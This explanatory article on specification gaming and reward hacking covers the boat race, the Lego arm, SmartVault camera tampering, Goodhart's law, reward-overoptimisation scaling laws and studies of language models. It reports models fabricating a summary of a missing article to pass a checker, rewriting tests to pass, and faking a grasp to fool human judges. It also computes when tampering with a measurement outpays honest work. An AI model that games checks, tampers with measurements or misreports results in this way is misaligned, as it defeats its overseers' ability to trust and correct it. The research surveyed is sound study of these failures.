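# Specification gaming: meeting the stated goal while defeating its purpose

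## What does it mean to meet a goal's wording and miss its purpose?

Specification gaming is a failure in which an AI system meets its goal as stated, but the people who set the goal do not get what they wanted. Suppose a system must keep a diamond safe in a vault, and its owners check on the diamond through a camera. The system passes the check if it guards the diamond, but it also passes if a thief takes the diamond and a photograph of it hangs in front of the lens. Or suppose the owners of an oracle, a system that only answers questions or makes forecasts, score it on how often its forecasts come true. If it forecasts a run on a bank, and customers who read the forecast hurry to withdraw their money, the oracle scores well for predicting an event it helped to cause.

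In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind give the usual definition: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The specification is everything that defines the system's goal in practice: instructions, the scoring formula, tests, sensors, human or automatic judges, and the environment in which the system trains or works. The intended outcome is what the designer wanted to happen, much of which stays unwritten. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The task rested on wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. Krakovna and colleagues add that such assumptions are mostly details the designer never thought of.

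Victoria Krakovna started collecting cases in 2018 with a post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, that merged several scattered lists. By 2020 the collection held about 60. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 stories of surprising AI behaviour, 16 of them first-hand accounts from researchers, and gaming is prominent among them. Such lists show that the failure occurs in many kinds of system, but they are little help in estimating how often, because people send in the striking cases and forget the dull ones.

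### Midas and Wiener

People described this problem long before computers existed. In the myth that Krakovna and colleagues retell, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and soon his food and drink turn to gold too.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, applied such tales to machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He observed that magic in stories is literal-minded. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum as consolation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener brought this up because machines could now learn. Checkers programs could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he expected someone to build a learning machine for nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on a war game, since they could not train it on real wars. If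 the rules for winning that game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might well produce a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but destroys the nation. The same article describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsalable bottles.

Wiener advised people to check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. People often repeat this advice without mentioning that he was writing about machines too fast for anyone to interrupt, where the people in charge learn what went wrong only after it is over. A wrong purpose in a slow machine is a nuisance, but someone can switch the machine off.

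### The Lego arm

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues set out to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints, its fingers had three, and each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds. Nobody programmed the movements; the arm learned them through reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. The reward is a number that code computes at every step from the state of the arm and the bricks. Training produces a policy, the rule the system uses to choose its next action in any situation.

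The obvious reward for this task, 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else, did not work. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, so it almost never stacks two bricks, and without any reward it has nothing to learn from. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, called shaping rewards. The arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it, and the full 1 for the stack. A brick counted as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, since that "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

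While the researchers were still designing these rewards, they tried a version that measured the height of the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the bottom face, which normally rests on the table. Turning the brick upside down raises that face by the brick's full height, so the arm collected the reward by flipping the brick instead of lifting it.

The same team ran into another failure unrelated to the reference point, which suggests the problem was more than a slip in the code. This time the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go cut off the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking arrived. Krakovna and colleagues list conditions that a fuller description of the stack would have to include, each obvious once someone has pointed it out: the brick's top face must lie above its bottom face, and its bottom face must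 line up with the top of the other brick.

The learning method was sound. When Popov and colleagues used the same kind of training that had produced the flip, but with better rewards and helpful starting positions, they got policies that stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

### The racing boat

The other classic case comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They were training agents (systems that act in an environment) on video games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Most people see at once that the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game's score goes up when a boat hits targets along the route, and progress along the course isn't directly rewarded. Clark and Amodei assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and used the score as the reward.

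The trained boat did not finish the race. It steered into a lagoon and went round in a circle, knocking down three targets each time they reappeared. On the way it caught fire, rammed other boats and drove against the direction of the race. Its average score was 20% above that of human players, and higher than anyone could reach by completing the course in the normal way. Because finishing the race would have lowered the boat's score, a better learning method would only have found the same strategy sooner.

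The score in CoastRunners is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome. Clark and Amodei explain that people use proxies because it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what they want a system to do, and an imperfect quantity that is easy to measure usually works well enough. The economist Charles Goodhart (2006) stated as a law that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Among human players, the score is a fair guide to racing because those who race well also hit plenty of targets. That relationship broke down once training relied on the score.

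The scoring rule was only partly to blame. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same score would probably not have produced a boat that circles forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. This is a good reason to count the environment as part of the specification, since someone who read the scoring rule without looking at the map would have found little wrong with it.

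### Where wording and purpose separate

The boat, the camera and the oracle go wrong in different places, and the difference decides what kind of repair has a chance.

In the boat example, the rule rewards the wrong thing. The boat earned its points by really hitting the targets, but hitting targets isn't the same as racing. The Lego arm belongs here too, because the simulator correctly reported the height of the bottom face, and the mistake was in writing the rule for that face. Dharna and colleagues describe a larger example from NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game whose players must fetch an amulet from the bottom and carry it back to the surface. Success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing, so researchers commonly train on the game's score, which rises with every monster killed. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early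 levels and killed monsters there. Cases like these need a better rule, which may be very hard to write, as it is in NetHack.

In the camera example, the rule (keep the diamond in the vault) is exactly what the owners want, but they can check it only by looking at a picture. A false picture can satisfy any rule checked this way, however carefully it is worded. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a version of this in code for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Short programs put a diamond object into a vault object, and test lines at the end print whether the word "Diamond" still appears in the vault's contents. In some programs the diamond disappears, but the function that describes the vault is also replaced with one that prints "Diamond" regardless. Roger and colleagues wrote these programs from templates as test material, so they show how such a deception works,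 not that a system came up with it. A system controlling a simulated robot hand did come up with something similar, hovering the hand between the camera and an object so that it looked to human judges like a grasp.

The oracle can change the fact on which its owners judge it. The rule looks reasonable and the measurement is accurate, since the forecast matched the event and a real queue formed outside the bank. But the rule relied on an unstated assumption that the forecast would not affect whether the event happened. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that has to satisfy its users' preferences. It can earn high reward either by giving people useful directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a related problem, in which a component of the objective amplifies itself until the objective no longer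 tracks the task.

On a broad reading of "specification", all of these are cases of bad rules, which is why a single definition covers them. The owners could have added "and leave the camera alone" or "and do not influence the event". But the added words would not help the diamond's owners much, because they would then need some way to check that nothing had touched the camera. They would also give the oracle's owners a new problem, since any forecast may influence the event through the people who read it. The borders between the kinds of case are not sharp either. Dharna and colleagues sort their own cases differently, into flawed rewards and environments with too few constraints, and concede that the boundary between them is fuzzy.

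### Reward hacking and tampering

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" in different ways. Dharna and colleagues treat it as another name for specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some people use it only for what happens during reinforcement learning, while others use it for the exploitation of any evaluation, during training or after. The term is most useful for specification gaming aimed at a reward or a score, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) formally defines it along those lines.

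A case from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues shows why the wider term is useful. They gave language models a set of small tasks, including an article to summarise, but left the article's file empty. The checking program looked only for an answer to every task in roughly the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the empty file, read the checking program, and then produced a summary of an article that did not exist. Its training was over, so no reward was shaping its behaviour, but it still met the literal specification while giving whoever had asked for the summary a fabrication.

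Measurement tampering means altering the sensors or records that show whether somebody met the goal, or feeding them false inputs. Roger and colleagues call it a specific type of specification gaming. Their everyday example is a coding model that forces its tests to pass and leaves the program broken.

Reward tampering is interference with the reward itself or the process that computes it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable enough agent could use the bug to set its own score. The boat earned its points without changing the scoring code, which Everitt and colleagues would call "gaming" the reward function and don't count as reward tampering. They do count tampering with the reward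 function's inputs, so a photograph in front of the lens is reward tampering by their definition whenever the camera feeds the reward. Roger and colleagues would call it measurement tampering.

### Failures of other kinds

Most failures of AI systems are not specification gaming. A robot arm that knocks the brick off the table fails to meet both the wording and the purpose of its goal, as does a program that gets a sum wrong and fails the test. Krakovna's original list was for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

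High scores earned by luck are harder to classify. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it. A wrong answer that passes a weak test by accident meets both conditions, but few people would call it a hack. The boat is a clearer case because training reinforced its circling for scoring well. Neither definition requires the system to have meant to cheat, so we can apply both without deciding whether a boat has intentions. Both do depend on what people intended, and Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to tell an undesirable trick from a welcome surprise.

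Goal misgeneralisation is the failure most easily confused with specification gaming. In goal misgeneralisation, the specification is correct but the system learns a different goal from it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which the only reward was 10 for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Going to the end had earned exactly the same reward in training as getting the coin, and the agent had learned the wrong goal.

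The two failures can be distinguished by score. The boat scored highly without finishing the race, whereas the agent that ran past the coin got nothing. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give an example that also includes incapacity. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When they swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it from sphere to sphere and accumulated negative reward, even though its past rewards were among its inputs. It had kept all its competence but did worse than an agent that stood still. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck in one spot.

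If the training environment is part of the specification, then always putting the coin in the same place looks like a flaw in the specification. The designers could have fixed it, since Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. So the reward was correct, but it is doubtful that the levels were. The agent's behavior still differs from specification gaming, because gaming requires satisfying the literal specification, and an agent that runs past the coin has not done so.

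## Why does a small gap between measure and purpose grow under optimisation?

Optimising against a proxy means searching through many candidates, such as policies, answers or programs, and keeping those that score best. A candidate may score well because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. A wider search finds better candidates, but also ones the proxy overrates more severely. The amount of harm depends on the kind of error the proxy makes.

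### The best of n candidates

Suppose each candidate has a true value V and a proxy score of V + E, where E is an error. V and E are drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score then has a correlation of 0.71 with the true value, which many people would accept in a measure. We then draw n candidates and keep the one with the highest proxy score.

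With 10 candidates, the winner has an average proxy score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 candidates, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. In both cases, half of the gain in proxy score is a gain in true value, because the true value V and the error E have the same distribution and so contribute equally, on average, to any given total. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general rule in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The share of the gain that is real equals the variance of V divided by the sum of the variances of V and E. If the error had three times the variance of the value, a quarter of the gain would be real.

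The gap between score and value has doubled, from 1.1 to 2.3, but so has the value. Anyone who expected a value of 4.6 will be disappointed, but still better off than if they had stopped at 10 candidates. As long as the errors behave like this, searching more candidates never lowers the value on average.

Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 contains a loophole that gives it a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −5. Ordinary candidates practically never reach 10, so a candidate with the loophole is selected whenever one appears. The chance that at least one of n candidates contains the loophole is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

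| Candidates | Winner's average true value, no loophole | Chance of finding the loophole | Winner's average true value, with loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | above 99.9% | −5.0 |

Every row uses the same specification. A developer whose weak system tries 10 candidates at a time gets a sound result in 99 runs out of 100, and could reasonably conclude that the proxy works. If the developer then moves to a system that tries 1,000, most runs find the loophole. The averages in the last column make the decline look smoother than it is, because each run either misses the loophole and does well or finds it and gets −5. Checking the correlation beforehand would not have helped much, because the loophole only lowers it from 0.71 to 0.65.

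These numbers are invented, but the two cases differ for a general reason, which is that the loophole makes very large errors more common than very large true values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the candidates with the highest proxy scores.

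### Four ways for the relationship to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the relationship between a proxy and a goal.

In the mild case, which they call regressional, selecting for the proxy also selects for its error. They say this is unavoidable with an inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to beat, using Bayesian statistics. Each is partly right. In the example above, halving every score gives a correct estimate of the winner's true value, but it doesn't change the order of the candidates, so the same candidate wins. Choosing from 10 candidates this way still loses value, because it gives 1.1 on average, while someone who could see the true values would get 1.5.

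In the extremal mechanism, selection leads to cases where the earlier relationship between measure and purpose no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in very strong winds, so measured wind speed predicts damage well only until the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. The loophole in the table is another extremal case. *Embedded Agency* rates this mechanism as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is sharp.

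In the causal mechanism, acting on the system changes the relationship between the measure and the purpose. For example, windmills sited using a model of wind speeds may alter the wind, even if the model contained no mistakes. One variety of this mechanism is metric manipulation, in which a person sets the measure directly, like a teacher who raises students' marks without teaching them anything.

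In the adversarial mechanism, a second agent has different goals from whoever chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the cobra effect. In the story behind the name, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The authorities had not accounted for breeding as a way to raise the number of dead cobras.

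The camera and the oracle both fit Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, although neither is their example. Hanging a photograph in front of the lens is metric manipulation, because it makes the picture look right without protecting the diamond. If the owners reward a system for the picture and it hangs the photograph, this is also a cobra effect. The oracle is closer to the windmills, because publishing its forecast changes the event it forecasts. If training then favours forecasts that help make themselves true, this too becomes a cobra effect. The cause the owners left out is the forecast's influence on its readers.

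The right remedy depends on the kind of error. More data will shrink regressional errors and some extremal ones. But records from a camera no one has tampered with contain no information about photographs, and records of unpublished forecasts don't show how readers react to published ones.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

The calculation assumed that a loophole existed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* shows that, in a strict sense, even careful designers can almost never find a proxy without one.

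Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under the reward function R₁, with later rewards discounted, and J₂(π) for the same under R₂. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from one policy, π, to another, π′, can raise the score under the proxy reward R₁ while lowering it under the true reward R₂. If a set of policies contains no such pair, the two reward functions are unhackable on that set.

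The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It leaves out the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

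The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy ranks higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, even though the true values are 0.6 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

The theorem generalises this to environments with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. It considers all stationary stochastic policies, meaning all rules that assign probabilities to actions based on the current state alone. If two reward functions are unhackable on that set, either one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same expected return, or the two rank all policies identically. An unhackable proxy is therefore either useless or equivalent to the true reward. The paper's abstract mentions only the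 trivial case, but the corollary it proves also allows for identical rankings.

The proof uses the fact that expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. For each state s and action a, let the visit count F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes a in s, again with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions. Each policy can be pictured as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and a reward function as a direction in that space. A policy's return is how far its point lies along that direction.

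Two reward functions that rank policies differently point in different directions, even when counting only the directions in which policies can move. Some small steps therefore increase one reward and decrease the other. Policies that can take such steps always exist, because a policy that gives every action some probability can shift those probabilities slightly to move in any direction the environment permits. A finite list of policies has gaps between them, and the paper proves that useful unhackable proxies then exist. Discarding all policies with poor proxy scores from the full set does not make the proxy unhackable, since the remaining policies still fill a region without gaps.

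The definition is very demanding, because a single wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if their true values differ only slightly or no training process would ever reach them. It also counts harmless pairs, in which a policy that scores very low on the proxy would do a great deal of good. The paper calls hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### What the proxy leaves out

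*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses stronger assumptions to show how bad the outcome gets. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot receives a proxy that includes fewer than L of them. The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot keeps increasing the proxy until it reaches the highest value the constraint allows, or without end if there is no highest value.

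The result depends on two further conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that utility must form a compact set. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, for any level of utility, however low, full optimisation is guaranteed to leave the person at or below that level if the minimum possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. The robot takes resources from the omitted attributes because doing so does not lower its score on the proxy.

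Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The best state sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can drop below zero, full optimisation raises those two to about 7.1 each and cuts diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of 14.1. This loss is significant but not catastrophic, so the theorem's "arbitrarily low" utility depends heavily on the assumption that omitted attributes can keep falling.

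Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two changes to the model that let the person benefit from the robot's optimisation. If the robot must hold every omitted attribute constant, and its proxy matches the person's utility on the rest, each gain on the proxy is also a gain for the person. If the person can revise the proxy often enough, and the robot wastes no resources, the person can guarantee improvement at each step, up to a point, by choosing carefully which attributes to mention.

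A proxy can also fail by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy gives a large reward for the real goal and a small one for a stepping stone towards it. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the stepping stone forever earns a higher average reward, so the optimal policy under the proxy never reaches the goal.

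### Curves and sudden drops

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward responds to optimisation in language models. Companies often train these models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people for the true reward at every step would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

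They measured the amount of optimisation by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For choosing the best of n answers, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of K, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for the best of n, and R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

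where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve climbs to a peak at d = α/2β and then falls. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

The fall in gold reward shows that the proxy's errors were not all mild and normally distributed, because with such errors the gold reward could only rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism. For instance, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher will keep doing so well past the point where extra length helps. Larger proxy models and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores.

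Later work has broadly confirmed the pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports it also for methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. One thing Gao and colleagues could not pin down was how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula. In their model, answers have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons provide all the information about them. No policy can then gain more than

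σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The square root is the same one that makes the mild case above so slow, where a hundred times as many candidates only doubled the gain. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), the data cannot support any further improvement, and additional optimisation only risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on the amount of data, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large model. The peak closely followed the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, although for the smallest proxy model ln M fitted just as well. Under the square-root formula, doubling the achievable gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power. The formula gives an upper limit on gains assuming normal distributions, so it cannot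 predict how far the true reward falls when the search finds a loophole.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for drops in true reward as agents trained on faulty proxies became more capable. They built nine proxies for four simulated tasks (road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and increased capability mainly by enlarging the agents' neural networks. Five of the nine proxies led to lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

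In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a motorway. The goal was a short average commute, but the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks let their car merge, which slowed the others a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed went up because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the passengers in the stopped car were stuck on the slip road.

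This well-known example is not typical. Of the four cases in which Pan and colleagues checked the correlation between proxy and true reward, it was the only one where the correlation was negative. Gaming also appeared where the correlation was clearly positive, as in the calculation with the loophole. Four proxies did no harm. In the Atari game, larger agents trained on a proxy that penalised shooting flew better, survived longer and collected more points.

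The two 2022 papers seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. The gold reward peaked at almost the same K for both. But both policies could already write competent answers at the start, and comparing them at equal K kept the amount of search roughly equal. In Pan and colleagues' tasks, a larger network could carry out manoeuvres that a smaller one could not. Size matters when it allows a model to find or use a loophole it otherwise couldn't, just as the number of candidates does in the table.

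### Does training find the loophole?

None of the theorems is enough to predict whether a given training run will end in gaming. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot optimises to the end, and the hackability theorem does not cover training. Real training is a limited search from a particular starting point, and it can miss a loophole or take a long time to find it.

The most direct evidence comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, the model was told in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution but was not shown the function, so it could write its own version that was easy to pass. *SimHack* defines the onset of gaming as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited the loophole.

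Models that gamed more often before training did not reliably reach this point sooner, and some took much longer. Runs with identical settings also differed. More attempts per problem could bring the onset forward, as expected from the table. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a loophole, the chance that at least one attempt finds it is 1.6% with 16 attempts and 6.2% with 64. Unlike choosing the best of n attempts, reinforcement learning then makes a successful exploit more likely in the next round, including on other problems.

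In these runs, a successful exploit earned the same reward as a correct solution. The exploit could still take over because correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so training seldom had one to reinforce. Deng and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why putting easy problems first led to an earlier onset of exploitation than many other orderings did.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, gives a small example of the same imbalance. A simulated robot could satisfy a dirt sensor by carrying dirt to a bin, which took a series of moves, or by covering it with a rug, which took one. Hand-written versions of the two strategies scored almost identically on the sensor, but the agent trained on the sensor covered dirt and never delivered any to the bin. Osei used a single fixed layout, so the result illustrates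 how an agent can learn an easy exploit instead of the intended behaviour, but not how often this happens.

Good behaviour early in training can be misleading. In the coding runs of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed. From about step 10 they tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success, so anyone who inspected them at step 20 would have seen gaming die out. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. The pattern held across five random seeds for each model.

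Optimisation reaches a loophole sooner when the model already knows about it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports gaming in all four models tested, but these models had either read a description of the loopholes in their instructions or trained on documents about the test environment. Instructions that forbade the exploits delayed and reduced them but did not prevent them. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), by contrast, some models learned to game the reward while others stayed honest under the same kind of training. Whether a system ends up using a loophole in its specification also depends on the model and on how the training proceeds.

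Developers have some room to act before a model starts exploiting a loophole. Pan and colleagues worried that sudden transitions come with little warning. But Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it predicted the typical onset of exploitation in a 4-billion-parameter model to within about 11%. They then used the simulator to choose better orderings of the same problems. In real training, these orderings postponed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings, with the loophole still open. The method needs a detector that already recognises the exploit, so it can't help with a loophole that nobody has noticed.

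## Why would a system tamper with a camera instead of doing the task?

People reward the system guarding the vault when they see a diamond on a screen, so it can earn the reward by protecting the diamond or by tampering with the camera. Some of the reasons it might tamper are simple arithmetic. Others depend on how the system learns and plans, and researchers disagree about those.

### The SmartVault

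The vault example comes from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of making AI systems safe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the machinery, so they build an AI system to do it.

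The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record if the system carried out those actions. People watch such videos and judge whether the outcome looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A search procedure then looks through many action sequences for one whose predicted video this second model rates highly.

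Most of these plans are far too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. The video shows a diamond on its pedestal whether a plan stops the thief, swaps the diamond for a fake, or interferes with the camera.

The photograph in front of the lens comes from a retelling on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). In it, a simulated thief tapes a picture of the diamond to the camera and leaves with the real one. The human observer sees what looks like a safe diamond and gives the episode a good rating, so training shifts the system towards helping thieves tape up photographs. This happens even if the system could have stopped the thief, because stopping thieves gets no better a rating than helping them.

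### From action to reward

The system's actions change the state of the vault. The camera takes a picture of that state, people judge the picture, and their judgement sets the reward. If s is the state of the vault, f(s) is the camera's picture of it, and g is the rule that turns pictures into rewards, then the reward is g(f(s)). If two states s₁ and s₂ produce the same picture, so that f(s₁) = f(s₂), they earn the same reward whatever g is.

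So stricter or cleverer judges cannot solve the problem, since they only change g. To tell a diamond from a photograph, the owners must change f, for instance by adding sensors. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the limits of this approach with a miniature vault. A robot moves around a grid, where it can push rocks and a diamond. The diamond sits on a plate that measures the weight of whatever is on it, and two cameras detect the colour of whatever is in front of them. After 200 time steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge of the grid. The robot can trap the robber, or it can put diamond-coloured objects in front of both cameras and an object of the right weight on the plate. The extra sensors make the forgery more laborious, but all three readings still come out right.

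Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they are unwilling to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat them all. They also dislike the idea of owners continually buying sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

To predict what the camera will show after the tampering, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. But the search scores only the predicted video, so this information doesn't affect which plan is chosen. As a remedy, Christiano and colleagues set out to find a way to extract the information from the predictor.

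### When tampering pays

Suppose an honest attempt to protect the diamond succeeds with probability 0.7. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so honest work earns 0.7 on average. Tampering always produces a good picture. It earns 1 if nobody notices and −1 if the owners catch it. If they catch it with probability q, tampering earns (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q on average, which is more than honest work earns whenever q is below 0.15.

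Suppose the thieves improve, so honest work succeeds with probability 0.2. Tampering is then the better choice whenever q is below 0.4. In general, if honest work succeeds with probability p, the threshold for q is (1 − p)/2. An inspection that catches one forgery in four is therefore enough to make honesty the better choice in the easy vault, but not in the hard one.

Hard tasks also tend to have weak checks. Owners who can't follow how a system protects a diamond will struggle to notice how it fakes one. A more capable system doesn't necessarily help. If honest success rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the detection rate needed to deter tampering drops to 0.05. But if the forgeries also improve, and the owners now catch 3 in 100 instead of 20 in 100, tampering pays where it did not before.

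These thresholds understate the risk of tampering because they assume that the system chooses once and sticks to its choice. A system might instead try the task honestly, watch the thief get away, and only then put up the photograph. Once the honest attempt has failed, honesty earns nothing, so tampering earns more on average whenever q is below 0.5, however easy the task was. With p at 0.7 and q at 0.3, trying honestly first and tampering only after failure earns 0.82 on average, compared with 0.7 for honesty alone and 0.4 for tampering from the start.

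| Chance that honest work succeeds | Tampering from the start pays if q is below | Share of accepted pictures that are false, if the system tampers only after failing and q is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 74% |

A heavier penalty lowers the thresholds. With a penalty of 9 instead of 1, tampering from the start in the easy vault is the better strategy only if q is below 0.03. But the penalty must come during training to have an effect. If the owners find the photograph a month after training ended, training has already rewarded the forgery.

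Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever behaviour gets more reward on average, among those the system happens to try. The same thresholds therefore apply even if the system doesn't reason about them and has no concept of cameras, owners or penalties.

### The grasping hand

The simulated hand mentioned earlier, which faked a grasp by hovering between the camera and an object, was probably such a system. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports the case as a side effect of a method for training systems without a written reward function. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. These choices train a reward model of the kind companies now use for language models. As training continues, the person compares more clips, chosen from those for which the reward model's predictions are least certain.

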